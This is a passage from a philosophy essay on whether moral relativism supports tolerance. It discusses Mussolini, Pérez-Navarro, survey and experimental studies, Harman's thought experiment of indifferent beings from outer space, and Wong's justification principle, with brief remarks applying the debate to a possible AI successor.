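Benito Mussolini gave relativism the competitive reading. Tilley closes his essay with a passage in which Mussolini calls relativism simply a fact and says that nothing is more relativistic than Fascism. Mussolini adds that a relativist who sees that no ideology is worth more than another will conclude that everybody is entitled to invent one and try to force it on other people "with all the energy of which he is capable". Tilley takes the passage from the philosopher Henry Veatch's *Rational Man* (1962), which cites Mussolini's *Diuturna* as the source.

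Herskovits started from nearly the same premise and concluded that we should respect every people's morals. Neither his conclusion nor Mussolini's follows, because each man added a principle about conduct to a premise about the standing of moral systems. Mussolini's claim about what "everybody" has a right to do sounds as non-relative as the duty Williams objected to.

The passage is a counterexample to the claim that relativists are always tolerant in practice, but it is not strong evidence of how relativism affects people. Tilley concedes that Mussolini may not have held the form of relativism the essay discusses, and a politician's philosophical account of his own movement is a poor guide to his motives.

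### Does anything go?

Opponents of relativism have often accepted the inference from relativism to tolerance and used it as an objection. The philosopher W. T. Stace argued in 1937 that people who believe any moral standard is as good as any other will tolerate widow-burning, human sacrifice, slavery and torture. If relativism does not entail tolerance, both this objection and Herskovits's argument fail, because they depend on that inference.

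"Anything goes" may mean that nobody is entitled to interfere or that nobody is entitled to judge. Critics who give up the first charge can still argue that a relativist who is free to fight the slavers might be unable to say that slavery is wrong.

Pérez-Navarro (2022), in *The Way Things Go*, thinks this charge is fair against one view called relativism and unfair against another. His examples are eating black pudding and female genital mutilation, but the Tatar raids can serve as an example too. Suppose a Tatar says that raiding Russians is not wrong, and Alice, who abhors slavery, hears him.

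Pérez-Navarro uses "contextualism" for the view that the truth of a moral claim depends on the standard relevant where the speaker makes it. On this view, the Tatar's claim is true, and so is Alice's claim that the raids are wrong. Pérez-Navarro argues that this gives the two standards equal standing and forces Alice to suspend judgment. He defends assessor relativism instead, under which Alice can assess the Tatar's claim only by her own standard and so has to call it false. She knows that it is true by Tatar standards, but she cannot "jump over" her own standard to a position from which both look equally valid.

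Pérez-Navarro's defence of assessor relativism is good, but it is too hard on contextualism. If Alice says "I am hungry" and the Tatar says "I am not hungry", both speak truly, and Alice has no reason to suspend judgment about whether she is hungry. A contextualist can likewise accept that the Tatar has said something true by his standards and still judge the raids wrong by her own. Pérez-Navarro would answer that Alice wants to know whether the raids are wrong, period, not just wrong by some standard. But a contextualist denies that this further question exists, so being unable to answer it need not stop her from judging the raids wrong. This matters for Harman, whom Pérez-Navarro classes as a contextualist committed to "anything goes".

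Pérez-Navarro makes the same charge against objectivists. Either they believe that their own standard is the objective one, which would make them infallible, or they admit that they might be mistaken, in which case they too have to suspend judgment. The dilemma is weak, because admitting that you might be mistaken does not require suspending judgment. Doctors know that any diagnosis might be wrong, and they still make diagnoses and treat patients based on them.

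If Pérez-Navarro is right about assessor relativism, Alice may condemn the raids, but that doesn't settle whether she should try to stop them. Her disapproval makes it possible for her to tolerate them, but it also gives her a motive to interfere.

### What a bridge premise adds

These repairs all fail because they lack a premise connecting relativism to a conclusion about conduct. One candidate is David Wong's principle that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) reports the same gap in the case of superintelligent AI. It argues that relativism may help people understand why humans and such an AI reach conflicting verdicts, but provides little help in deciding what to do about the conflict. The paper treats this as a shortcoming. A relativist could reply that people get guidance about conduct from their moral frameworks,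 which relativism was never meant to replace.

Once an argument has a bridge premise, we can ask how much relativism still contributes. Ressler suggests replacing relativism with mere disagreement and seeing whether tolerance still follows. Suppose nobody should stop people from doing what they sincerely believe to be their duty. Some Tatars believed it was their duty to go on raids, so nobody should stop those Tatars. An objectivist who accepted this principle would have to let them carry on just as a relativist would, so relativism contributes nothing to this argument.

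Bennigson argued that agent relativism can support tolerance when combined with principles that people already hold about when interference is permissible. Suppose that we may interfere only with people who are doing wrong. An objectivist who accepts this principle may stop the Tatars, because slave raiding is wrong whoever does it, but an agent relativist who accepts it may not, because the raiders do no wrong by Tatar norms. Ressler doubts that this approach escapes the objection that the added principles alone support tolerance. With a principle like this one it does, because tolerance follows from relativism and the principle together, and from neither alone.

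But the principle is hard to believe. It would forbid an agent relativist among the Cossacks to defend his village. Most people think they may restrain a sleepwalker who is waving a carving knife, even though he is doing nothing wrong. Relativists also have to say that the principle holds only relative to frameworks that include it, so the easterners with their boats can reject it. And if we replace it with Mussolini's principle, the same relativism supports conquest.

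Anyone who argues from relativism that humans should let a successor pursue its ends therefore has to state a bridge premise and defend it on moral grounds. By the relativist's own account, that defence can succeed only with people whose framework gives them some reason to accept the premise.

Tilley describes a tolerant policy that an objectivist could hold without relying on relativism. Under this policy, we should interfere with an act only if it seriously violates someone's autonomy or causes significant physical or psychological injury, it does not defend an innocent person, and our interference is likely to remedy the harm. People who sincerely accepted this policy would not interfere with most acts they thought wrong, but they would still try to stop a slave raid if they had a good chance of succeeding.

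### Does believing relativism make people more tolerant?

A defender might give up the logical claim and hold only that people who believe relativism become more tolerant. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whom Pérez-Navarro cites with approval, thinks that relativism makes intolerance psychologically hard to sustain, though it does not entail tolerance. Tilley called this kind of view armchair psychology in 1994, but there is now some evidence about it, mostly from questionnaires.

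In the nine samples of *Relativism or tolerance?*, relativists tended to be more tolerant, and Moss and colleagues describe the two measures as highly correlated. But two of the researchers, Lauren Collier-Spruel and Mike Furr, report in *You can agree disagree or not*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, that 71% of the people who scored low on relativism scored high on tolerance. So even if relativism helps people to be tolerant, most of these people were tolerant without it.

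Wright and Pölzler (2021), in *Should morality be abolished?*, looked at the connection issue by issue. They gave 159 people a list that included selling children on the internet, helping terminally ill patients to die and eating factory-farmed meat. The participants sorted the items into moral issues, social conventions, personal choices and facts. They then said whether, if people disagreed about an item, one side had to be wrong, even if they came from different cultures. Finally, they answered questions about tolerance, such as whether a law against the behaviour would be acceptable and whether they would publicly shame somebody for it.

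People were less tolerant about the moral issues they regarded as objective than about other moral issues, which they treated much like social conventions. Wright and Pölzler then used a statistical model to separate the effect of objectivism from that of strong conviction. They estimated how many standard deviations intolerance rises when one factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The estimate was 0.58 for conviction and 0.12 for objectivism, but the objectivism estimate was not statistically significant. In a second study, with 251 people, the estimates were 0.49 and 0.23, and both were significant. Objectivism may therefore have some effect of its own, but strength of conviction mattered much more.

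Correlations like these cannot show that objectivism makes people intolerant. In the first study, 62% of participants treated the wrongness of selling children as objective, compared with 18% for helping terminally ill patients to die. People are presumably less tolerant of selling children because it is so much worse, and that may also be why they call its wrongness objective. People's tolerance could also affect whether they believe in objective morality. Moss and colleagues cite an experiment by Yilmaz and colleagues (2020) in which manipulating people's tolerance towards other groups reduced this belief.

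A further problem is that someone who saw nothing wrong with a behaviour would score as very tolerant on Wright and Pölzler's measure, even though they had nothing to tolerate. The overall score included whether participants would publicly advocate the behaviour and whether they thought that someone who did it would be a bad person.

Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect. In *Moral Believer or Moral Problem-Solver?*, Zhang, Tong and Peng (2024) randomly assigned 150 people in China to read one of three short texts about marriage customs. One text presented morality as absolute, one as a product of culture, and one as a tool for solving a society's problems. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable they would find a roommate who thought polygamy was sometimes all right. The average was 3.96 after the relativist text, 3.10 after the problem-solving text and 2.16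 after the absolutist text. The choice of text accounted for about 15% of the variation in the answers, a large effect for such a short text.

The cause of the effect is less clear. No group read a neutral text, so the relativist text may have had no effect while the absolutist text, which argued that monogamy is the only ethical form of marriage, made its readers less tolerant. The relativist text also encouraged its readers to respect other cultures' norms without imposing their own values. That encouragement is a bridge premise, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of relativism from the effect of teaching tolerance directly.

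Readers of the relativist text were also more willing to take advantage of a pricing mistake at an automated checkout, averaging 3.38 out of 7 compared with 2.54 for readers of the absolutist text. If relativism makes people less committed to their own standards, some apparent tolerance may be weaker disapproval. The evidence is mixed, since both groups reported about the same amount of change in their views on monogamy.

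The newest evidence comes closer to tolerance proper because it concerns practices that participants opposed. *Moral absolutism drives support for bans* (Goyal et al., 2025) reports two experiments in which exposure to moral relativism reduced support for banning such practices, among liberals and conservatives alike. Another experiment in the paper suggests a reason for caution about the correlations between absolutism and support for bans. According to PsyPost's *Moral absolutism explains support for bans better than conservative or liberal ideology*, people who had to answer in a hurry agreed more with absolutist statements, apparently because time pressure increases the desire for definite answers. The same desire might independently make bans attractive.

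"Relativism" may also have a different meaning in this research. *Studies reveal the real political divide is over the nature of morality*, an article on the same contrast published by the Institute of Art and Ideas, defines moral relativism as the view that moral judgment depends on circumstances, intentions and cultural meaning. Most objectivists accept that circumstances and intentions matter, just as they accept that Jack and Mary should drive on different sides of the road. If the participants learned relativism in this sense, the experiments show that people become less keen on bans when they think about context. They could learn to do this and still believe that one moral framework is correct.

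## Indifferent beings from outer space: Harman on enemies outside the agreement

Gilbert Harman thought that it would not be wrong of some beings to kill us, but that we would still fight them. In *Moral Relativism Defended*, he imagines intelligent beings from outer space who land on Earth and care nothing for human life or happiness. The fact that an action would injure one of us gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman finds it odd to say that these beings ought to avoid injuring us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack us. But he expects that we would resist an attack and judge the attackers to be terrible enemies whom we must repel or even destroy.

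Harman thinks that "it is wrong of them" implies that the visitors have a reason to stop. Since they have none, he can deny that they do wrong and still hold that we may have a reason to stop them. This combination will seem strange to anyone who infers tolerance from relativism, because they would expect us to have no complaint against beings who do nothing wrong.

### What we can say about a contented killer

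Harman's relativism covers only what he calls inner judgments. These are judgments that somebody ought or ought not to do something, or that it was right or wrong of them to do it. He thinks we make them only about agents our moral considerations could motivate. We don't assume those considerations could motivate somebody when we call them a savage, a traitor or an enemy.

Harman's human example is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who has learned since childhood to respect members of the "family" and despise everybody else. His assignment is to kill a bank manager named Bernard J. Ortcutt. Telling him that he should not do it would only amuse him, unless we pointed out that he might get caught. Harman concludes, in a passage Lomasky quotes, that "it would be a misuse of language" to say that the man ought not to kill Ortcutt. We can still call him a criminal and send the police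 after him. Harman takes the same view of a band of cannibals who eat a shipwreck's sole survivor.

This sounds less absurd once Harman has distinguished four uses of "ought":

- *Expectation.* Detectives who are waiting at the bank after a tip-off may say that the killer ought to arrive soon.
- *Rationality.* The killer ought to go in by the back door, because that is the more sensible way to do what he has come to do.
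- *Ought to be.* It ought not to be the case that members of Murder, Incorporated go around killing people. This means that it is a terrible thing that they do.
- *Ought to do.* The killer morally ought not to kill Ortcutt.

Only the "ought to do" judgment is an inner judgment, and it is the only one Harman finds out of place. He divides "wrong" in a similar way. We can say that the killing was wrong, but not that it was wrong *of the killer* to do it. So a relativist of Harman's kind can say that the visitors' attack is wrong and ought not to happen, but not that the visitors are failing to do something they have reason to do.

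In a footnote, Harman credits Thomas Nagel with observing that when we say something ought not to have happened, we often suppose that somebody should have done something about it. We wouldn't say that a hurricane ought not to have killed fifty people just because the deaths were terrible, but we might say it if the authorities should have had an evacuation plan. If Nagel is right, the "ought to be" judgment is more useful than it looks, because someone who says that the invasion ought not to succeed is probably making a demand on the people who could prevent it.

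Harman also finds it odd to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews, because it sounds too weak. He thinks it sounds odd because Hitler was beyond the reach of moral considerations, not because the crime was so enormous. He compares Hitler with Stalin, who also had millions of people killed. Someone who believes that Stalin dreaded the murders but went ahead in anguish, because he thought the alternative was an even greater disaster, could say without oddity that it was still wrong of Stalin to do it. Harman's explanation is that the Stalin this person imagines felt the force of the moral considerations against the murders.

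Lomasky replies that the enormity of Hitler's crimes is enough to explain the oddity. Suppose your friend has just run over a pedestrian and you calmly remark that obliterating pedestrians is wrong, both in general and on this occasion. The remark is true, but it is ludicrous because its tone doesn't fit what has happened. The comparison with Stalin does not quite rule this explanation out. The sympathetic story presents Stalin as more responsive to moral considerations, but it also makes what he did look less monstrous, so we can't tell which change removes the oddity.

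### The four-place "ought"

Harman expresses his claim about inner judgments as a formula, Ought(*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*), where *A* is an agent, *D* is a type of act, *C* is the considerations we are taking into account, and *M* is certain motivating attitudes (goals, desires or intentions). The formula means roughly that, given that *A* has attitudes *M* and given considerations *C*, the best reasons support *A*'s doing *D*.

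Everybody accepts that "ought" is relative to considerations. Considering that you promised, you ought to attend the council meeting, but considering that you are the only living relative, you ought to go to the funeral. All things considered, it may be unclear what you ought to do. Harman uses this relativity as a model for relativity to motivating attitudes, which is harder to notice because the speaker, the audience and the agent usually share those attitudes. It is easier to see when a speaker appeals to attitudes he does not share. A spy whose friend has found him out might say, "As a citizen, you ought to turn me in, but I hope you don't." This may be true relative to a citizen's loyalties, but it is not an inner judgment, because the spy isn't endorsing those loyalties.

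Let *A* in the formula be the visitors and *D* be sparing a city. If *M* is our concern for human life, the judgment presupposes that the visitors have this concern, and they don't. If *M* consists of their own aims, it may be true that they ought to flatten the city, but a human who said so would be in the spy's position and would not be approving of it. Now let *A* be the human race and *D* be resisting. Humans by and large share an intention to protect one another, so "we ought to resist" can be a true inner judgment that humans make about themselves. Both parts of Harman's verdict can therefore hold, because they concern different agents with different motives.

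The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Harman's relativism as a combination of agent and appraiser relativism, because he assumes that the person judging and the person judged are parties to the same agreement. A simple agent relativist would judge the visitors by the visitors' own framework and might find that they act rightly. On Harman's view, it would be as odd for us to say that it was right of them to attack as to say that it was wrong of them. His view therefore doesn't give the visitors a moral permission that we might have to respect.

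In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman holds that a moral demand still applies to people who reject it only through ignorance or bad reasoning, so ignorance alone does not exempt a being from inner judgments. The demand not to kill us would therefore apply to visitors who flattened cities because they mistook the inhabitants for machinery. Harman's indifferent visitors are different because they know exactly what we are, so their rejection of the demand is not due to ignorance.

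### Is it odd, or only pointless?

Lomasky accepts that there is something dubious about telling the killer he ought not to kill Ortcutt, but he thinks the remark is merely useless.

Harman compares this remark with others that really make no sense. If Jones's station wagon hits a pedestrian, we may blame Jones, but it would be senseless to tell the station wagon that it ought not to have done it. Or suppose a man in a park strokes a child's hair and frightens the child, and we learn that brain damage prevents the man from understanding that he could frighten anyone. It would be a mistake to keep saying that he ought not to have done it, though we may still want someone to look after him. No inner judgment could influence the station wagon or this man.

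The killer is different. Suppose we tell him that we all have our jobs to do, that his is to kill Ortcutt, and that he ought to go and get it over with. He would understand this, and it might even encourage him. So "you ought to kill Ortcutt" makes sense when we say it to him, and Lomasky argues that if a statement makes sense, its denial should make sense too. We don't bother to tell him that he ought not to kill Ortcutt because moral talk is mainly for influencing what people do, and it won't influence him.

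Harman could answer that the encouraging remark is probably about what is rational for the killer or what the family's code requires. Denying the remark also makes sense, but the denial means only that the family's code does not require the killing, which isn't what a horrified bystander wants to say. Lomasky objects that Harman can't assume his own theory of agreements to explain the example away. But Harman distinguishes the uses of "ought" before he introduces that theory, and a person could accept the distinctions without accepting the theory.

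Lomasky's other example is harder for Harman. An ardent Kantian hates murder but also thinks people should keep their promises, and knows that the killer has agreed to a contract. If we tell this Kantian, "He ought not to kill Ortcutt", we say something ordinary and useful, even though we both know the killer would laugh at it. Harman would have to say we mean only that the killing ought not to happen. But the Kantian was wondering whether the promise gives the killer a duty, which is a question about what the killer ought to do. Lomasky seems to be right about this case.

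If Lomasky is also right about the visitors, it would be wrong of them to attack us, even though telling them so would be useless. We would then have at least as much reason to resist as Harman thinks, because we would be defending ourselves against wrongdoers. Harman and Lomasky disagree about what we can truly say about the visitors, but neither gives us any reason to submit to them.

### Could reason alone give the visitors a reason?

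Harman assumes, in the tradition of Aristotle and Hume, that a person's reasons for acting come from their goals, desires or intentions. Followers of Kant think that reason itself can motivate people. If they are right, the visitors have a reason not to hurt us simply because they are rational, whatever they want.

In 1975 Harman put this objection aside, saying that he would assume the Kantian approach is wrong and leave a full discussion for another time. This is a large assumption, because without it he can't claim that the visitors might have no reason at all to spare us.

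In his 1978 work, Harman argues that a moral demand applies only to people who have a compelling reason to comply, whereas a legal demand applies to everyone in a certain area who meets certain conditions, whether or not they have any reason to obey it. Someone has such a compelling reason if, were they informed and rational enough, they could reach a decision to comply through sound practical reasoning. Harman is inclined to think that some professional criminals would never reach that decision. They have no qualms about killing for gain, and they need not be ignorant, stupid, confused or mentally ill. He says that philosophers who claim otherwise have argued unconvincingly, and that psychology does not settle the matter, because the theories of the Gestalt psychologists and Jean Piaget support one view while psychoanalysis and Clark Hull's theory of learning support the other.

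This fairly reports a stalemate but does not refute Kant. A Kantian will say that Harman has simply described the criminals as rational, when the dispute is over whether anyone could be fully rational and still have no qualms about killing.

Externalists about moral obligation, who need not be Kantians, can object that "reason" is ambiguous. The visitors may lack a *motivating* reason to spare us and still have a *justifying* reason, meaning a reason to think that they ought to. Harman replies that nobody has given any evidence of this ambiguity. He also thinks this explanation of justifying reasons is circular, because to think that you ought to do something is already to think that you have reasons to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless calls Harman's view controversial. It notes that many people think a moral judgment can apply to someone whether or not it motivates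 them, and that some relativists, including David Wong, also criticise the view.

If the Kantians are right, better reasoning would lead the visitors to care about what happens to us, so their ends are not alien in the strict sense and it would be worth arguing with them. But they might be slow to recognise this reason to care, and it would not protect anyone until they did.

### The Martian test

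Harman also used a version of the visitors to find out who is a relativist. He had suggested that a significant number of people may be relativists, and the philosopher Stephen Stich wondered whether the proportion differs between cultures. In *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?*, Stich complains that he can't study this because he doesn't understand what Harman means by relativism. Harman had defined it partly in terms of how to assign truth conditions to moral judgments (what it takes for them to be true), and Stich points out that his grandmother would have no clear idea what that meant.

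Harman's reply, *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, offers a test that a grandmother could take, based on his class discussions. In it, Martians land on Earth, and none of our weapons can hurt them. They do not care about human beings at all and have no reason to refrain from harming them. Harman asks whether it might still be true that the Martians morally ought to refrain.

Some students say no, and Harman thinks this strongly suggests that they are relativists. Others say that the Martians ought to refrain and have a moral reason to. Harman then reminds them that he asked them to suppose the Martians had no reason at all. Some of these students then conclude that it would not be wrong of the Martians to harm people, and Harman is inclined to think that only a relativist could respond like this. The rest say they thought he meant no reason of *self-interest*, and that they don't see how the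 Martians could lack a moral reason. He takes this as very strong evidence that they are not relativists.

As Harman acknowledges, the test relies on his own view that moral demands give reasons to everyone they apply to. An externalist who believed in objective moral truths could answer that the Martians would be acting wrongly even though they have no reason to refrain. That answer fits none of Harman's three patterns. Also, students who change their minds when their professor points out a contradiction may just be deferring to him.

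The answers also don't show whether the students are tolerant, because a student can think it would not be wrong of the Martians to harm people without thinking that people should let them. In this version people could not stop the Martians anyway, whereas in 1975 Harman wrote about repelling the visitors or even destroying them.

### A bargain between unequal parties

The Martians' invulnerability also matters because Harman thinks morality comes from bargaining. His formula requires shared motivating attitudes but does not say where people get them. He hypothesizes, though he says he can't prove it, that they are intentions to keep to an agreement. People have an agreement in this sense when each intends to act in a certain way on the understanding that the others intend to do so too. Nobody has to sign anything or remember consenting. People have actually reached this agreement, by adjusting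 to each other, and in *Rationality in Agreement* Harman contrasts it with the theory of John Rawls, who asks what principles people would agree to in an imaginary situation of fair equality.

Harman's main evidence is a puzzle about harming and helping. Most people think a doctor must not cut up one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, even though doctors have a duty to help as many patients as they can. This would be hard to understand if morality came from sympathy, because there are five people to sympathise with on one side and only one on the other. Harman explains it by the unequal power and wealth of the parties to the agreement. Everyone benefits if everyone tries not to harm anyone else. But under a strong duty of mutual aid, the rich and the strong would provide most of the help and get little in return. The likely compromise is a strong duty not to harm and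 a weaker duty to help.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that without any agreement a rich party loses 30 points a year to other people's attacks and gains 10 by attacking them, while a poor party loses 20 and gains 12. A no-harm pact would end both the losses and the gains. A strong duty of aid would move 25 points from the rich party to the poor one, and a weak duty would move 5.

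| Agreement | Rich party | Poor party |
|---|---|---|
| No-harm pact alone | 30 − 10 = +20 | 20 − 12 = +8 |
| No-harm pact with strong aid | 20 − 25 = −5 | 8 + 25 = +33 |
| No-harm pact with weak aid | 20 − 5 = +15 | 8 + 5 = +13 |

The rich party would rather have no agreement than one that requires strong aid, but it would accept weak aid if the poor party refused to sign without it. This also suggests an answer to Lomasky, who objects that self-interested rich people would reject even a weak duty of charity. They would reject it if the agreement covered only charity, but here they accept it in exchange for safety.

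Now suppose there is also a visitor that loses nothing to human attacks and gains 15 points by taking what it wants from humans. The no-harm pact is worth 0 − 15 = −15 points to the visitor. If it gained nothing by harming humans, the pact would be worth 0, and it would still have no reason to sign. Humans could bring it into the agreement only by offering something worth more than 15 points that it could not take.

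A similar problem can arise among humans. Lomasky reports an objection by the philosopher Christopher New, who imagines one person who is strong but poor and another who is weak but rich. The weak, rich person would welcome a no-harm pact. The strong, poor person would refuse it, having little to fear from others and a lot to take from them. So not everyone benefits from a duty not to harm.

Harman answered that the rich can afford armies. In *Relativism and Rights*, Lomasky (1980) replies that the poor usually outnumber the rest of society and that their numbers also give them power, so the outcome will vary between societies. He also asks why the parties would count infanticide as a serious harm, when infants have notoriously little bargaining power. He adds that the rich and the poor are about equally likely to need a new organ, so one might expect them to agree more easily on redistributing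 organs than on redistributing income.

Lomasky thinks Harman's explanation would also undermine the belief it explains. If people discovered that the duty to help is weak only because the rich would not accept a stronger one, they would probably lose some of their confidence that harming is worse than failing to help. Harman objected that this assumes relativism is false. Lomasky agrees that it does, but answers that Harman was supposed to be using our moral intuitions as evidence for relativism, and so can't dismiss the ones that count against it.

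Lomasky's explanation of the puzzle comes from the tradition of John Locke. On this view, each person has their own life to lead, and rights protect them from interference. People can plan their lives to avoid a limited number of ways of harming others, but they can't plan to avoid being in a position to help, because other people's potential needs have no limit. A strong duty of aid would therefore put everyone permanently on call. Lomasky admits that he has not shown this theory to be true. But Harman was arguing that his hypothesis explained something nothing else could, and a plausible rival is enough to weaken that argument.

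On a Lockean view, the visitors would violate our rights by attacking us even if they had never agreed to anything. Harman (1980), in *Moral Relativism as a Foundation for Natural Rights*, argued that relativism provides the only plausible foundation for such rights. Lomasky answers that natural rights are by definition rights that people have simply because they are people, whereas rights that come from an agreement hold only among those who have accepted it. He seems to be correct, and the difference matters here because a right that depended on the visitors' agreement would give us no claim against them.

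### What people inside the agreement owe to outsiders

Anyone who does not share the intentions that make up the agreement is outside it, and Harman says that in extreme cases such people are outlaws or enemies. An AI system could be an outsider in the same sense. But Harman denies that those inside may therefore do whatever they like to outsiders, because the agreement may include terms for dealing with outlaws and enemies. If humans had agreed never to torture prisoners, for example, it would be wrong of a soldier to torture a captured visitor, even though the visitor had no duties towards the soldier.

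This is as close as the 1975 article comes to a duty of tolerance. The duty depends entirely on what people have agreed to, and a different group might have agreed to take no prisoners.

Harman thinks that people can also have moral concern for beings with whom they could never bargain. Nobody has made a deal with animals, yet most people object to cruelty towards them. He explains that people who reason about what to do try to make their attitudes cohere, and a plan to avoid cruelty to people but not to animals seems arbitrary. They also try to satisfy their basic needs and to change their existing attitudes as little as possible, and these aims can outweigh coherence. Harman thinks this is why our attitudes towards animals are weak and wavering, and why we use animals in ways we would not use people.

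Harman can answer Lomasky's question about infants by appealing to coherence. He observes that people once found infanticide as acceptable as many now find abortion, and he thinks a desire for coherent attitudes did much to change their minds. The reply is reasonable, but it means bargaining explains less of morality than he suggests in his main argument.

Visitors who avoided cruelty among themselves might feel the same pull towards sparing us, and then they would not be completely indifferent. But humans who avoid cruelty to one another often treat chickens cruelly, so this possibility is not very reassuring.

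Harman imagines a society with hereditary slavery in which the owners' morality contains nothing against the practice except weak considerations of coherence. He thinks we can call that society unjust, but that it would be out of place to say the owners were morally wrong to keep slaves. Unlike animals, the slaves can organise and threaten to rebel, and it may then become rational for the owners to accept a new agreement that includes them. So for Harman, resistance can bring people who owe us nothing into a morality in which they owe us something. This might work on visitors we could hurt, though not on the invulnerable Martians.

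Harman also doubts that people could sincerely agree not to defend themselves. Following Thomas Hobbes, he argues that you can't rationally intend to do something later if you know that you won't do it when the time comes. People know that if somebody threatened their lives they would try to survive, whatever they had decided beforehand. So except in very special circumstances, they can't intend not to defend themselves, and Harman thinks this explains why we regard self-defence as a right that nobody can give away. Hardly anybody, then, could sincerely enter an agreement that required humans to let the visitors kill them. The argument covers only threats to life, however. People could sincerely intend to give up their land or their government.

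Some pacifists believe that it would be wrong of them to take part in killing but are unwilling to say that it is wrong of other people. Harman treats this as a morality with one member, in which a person has reached an understanding with themselves. Such a pacifist could refuse to fight the visitors without accusing those who fight of doing wrong.

Harman often recommends compromise between humans who disagree. In *Moral Relativism and Moral Objectivity*, Harman and Thomson (1995) debate whether moral questions have objective answers. Harman compares moral disagreements to disagreements about what to pay for a house, where no price is correct in advance except in relation to some framework. According to *What are we arguing about?* (2005), a set of lecture slides on his view, critics worry that relativism encourages people to give up on moral disputes too early. Harman responds that endless,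 inconclusive debate has its own drawbacks, and that when two sides simply want different outcomes, they do better to bargain than to keep citing evidence.

Compromise requires more than tolerance does, because both sides have to change what they do instead of just leaving each other alone. But people bargain only when each side has something that the other wants and can't simply take. So Harman's reason for compromising with our neighbours doesn't extend to beings from outer space who want nothing from us, or who can take whatever they want.

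## Censorship, genital cutting and abortion: Wong on justifying interference

David Wong, a relativist who wrote his doctoral thesis under Harman, thinks relativism can help give people a reason to be tolerant. He accepts much of Williams and Harrison's criticism of earlier arguments from relativism to tolerance. But according to 鍾's *Rethinking the Relation Between Moral Relativism and Tolerance* (2021), Wong thinks both critics overlooked the possibility that anthropologists who inferred tolerance from relativism were also relying on an unstated ethical principle, and that the two together might support tolerance even though relativism alone does not. 鍾 compares relativism to a map, which helps you decide which way to turn only once you have chosen a destination.

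### The justification principle

Wong stated the missing principle in *Moral Relativity* (1984), deriving it from Kant's idea that people are ends in themselves. Under this justification principle, we should not interfere with other people's ends unless we could justify the interference in a way that would be acceptable to them if they were fully rational and knew all the relevant circumstances. Interfering without such a justification denies them "the respect due rational beings".

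The principle does not require anyone's actual consent. For example, a passer-by may knock a cup of poisoned water out of a man's hand, because the man would accept this if he knew about the poison.

It is less obvious what counts as justifying something *to* somebody. 鍾 takes Wong to mean that we have to appeal to beliefs and motives the other person already has. If we could appeal to our own moral beliefs instead, the principle would permit almost any interference we sincerely thought right. On 鍾's reading, a racist who thinks that people should respect members of their own race might have to accept interference on behalf of other races once he learned that their members don't differ from his own in any way that matters to him.

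The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with censorship. Suppose our framework includes an individual right to free speech, and another society restricts its press for the good of the community, as its own framework allows. May we force that society to lift those restrictions?

1. We should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed.
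2. Our justification for interfering is that individuals have a right to free speech.
3. If relativism is true, this right holds in our framework and not in theirs, and neither facts nor logic favour our framework.
4. So they would have no reason to accept our justification, however rational and well informed they were.
5. So we should not force them to free their newspapers.

Because step 1 is a principle of our own framework, the argument avoids the inconsistency that Williams found in vulgar relativism.

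In a real case, step 2 would probably be the weak point, because we might have other justifications. Suppose the censors prevent newspapers from reporting that a factory is poisoning the city's water. They restrict the press for the good of the community, but this restriction harms it, so we could object on the basis of their own values. The argument supports tolerating censorship only where the dispute really is about values.

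The word "they" also obscures a difficulty. A government that closes a newspaper is interfering with its editor, who may reject the framework the government appeals to. If we pressed the government to let her publish, we would have to justify this to the officials, but she might reasonably ask why we should justify ourselves to people who haven't justified themselves to her.

### What relativism adds

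Objectivists can also accept the justification principle, but it usually restrains them less than it restrains relativists. If Kant was right that reason gives everyone the same basic moral law, and if that law includes a right to free speech, a fully rational censor would accept our interference. The principle would still protect the censor from interference based on our mistakes, but not on a correct moral judgment.

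If relativism is true, we can no longer assume that rational people would agree with a correct judgment, so the same principle covers more cases. Wong's argument therefore passes Ressler's test. If we replaced relativism with mere disagreement, tolerance would no longer follow, because the censors might disagree with us only because they are ignorant or reason badly.

But views other than relativism could also support step 4, which requires only that rational, well-informed censors would have no reason to accept our justification. A moral sceptic, who thinks that nobody can know moral truths, could accept this, and so could someone who thinks that moral judgments are neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both views are compatible with moral disagreements that reason can't resolve. Even an objectivist could accept it, if she thought that some people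 have no reason to do what is objectively right.

### When other duties outweigh the principle

鍾 reports Harrison's objection to Wong that the justification principle, applied strictly, might prevent people from doing anything important. Somebody will object to nearly every significant action. And if you have to give up an interference because you can't justify it to me, then I seem to be interfering with you and to owe you a justification. Cossacks who accepted the principle would apparently need an argument that rational Tatars would accept before driving off a Tatar slave raid.

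Wong answers that the principle creates only a prima facie duty, which other duties can outweigh. The Cossacks also have a duty to protect their children, and they could reasonably give it much more weight. Wong's own example is same-sex marriage. Its opponents must not ban it merely because it disgusts them, and same-sex couples don't have to stay unmarried to spare their opponents' feelings.

This reply avoids paralysis but weakens the case for tolerance. Wong thinks no general procedure determines whether the duty not to interfere outweighs other duties. He suggests that people can sometimes compromise by holding back in some respects and acting on their convictions in others.

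Wong applied his argument to abortion at the end of the same chapter. Abortion is a hard case because many people who would ban it believe that it kills somebody. Suppose Alice thinks a foetus has the moral standing of a child and Claudia does not, though they agree on all the facts of embryology. If neither facts nor logic favour either view, Alice can't justify a ban to Claudia, and the justification principle gives her a reason not to support one. But Alice also believes she should protect innocent life. If she thinks this duty is weightier, she can support a ban while accepting both relativism and the principle. Or she could compromise by not interfering with abortion clinics, while refusing to work in them and trying to persuade women not to use them.

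Alice might also deny that only Claudia is owed a justification. In her view, an abortion interferes with the foetus, which can't accept or reject any argument. Whether the principle protects the foetus as well as Claudia depends on the foetus's moral standing, which is what they disagree about.

Harrison also argued that if Alice lets Claudia's rejection of a ban outweigh her own convictions, she must regard Claudia's framework as more reasonable than hers. Wong replies that she is only weighing two principles within her own framework. 鍾 objects that to apply one of these principles, Alice must consult Claudia's framework to find out what she may do. But Wong's reply seems right. A host who doesn't serve pork to a Muslim guest has to find out what the guest's religion forbids, but does so out of hospitality, without accepting any of its rules. 鍾 also suspects that most people in Alice's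 position would follow their own moral judgment. They probably would, which shows that tolerance is difficult, but they could still have a reason for it.

### Kant's principle without Kant

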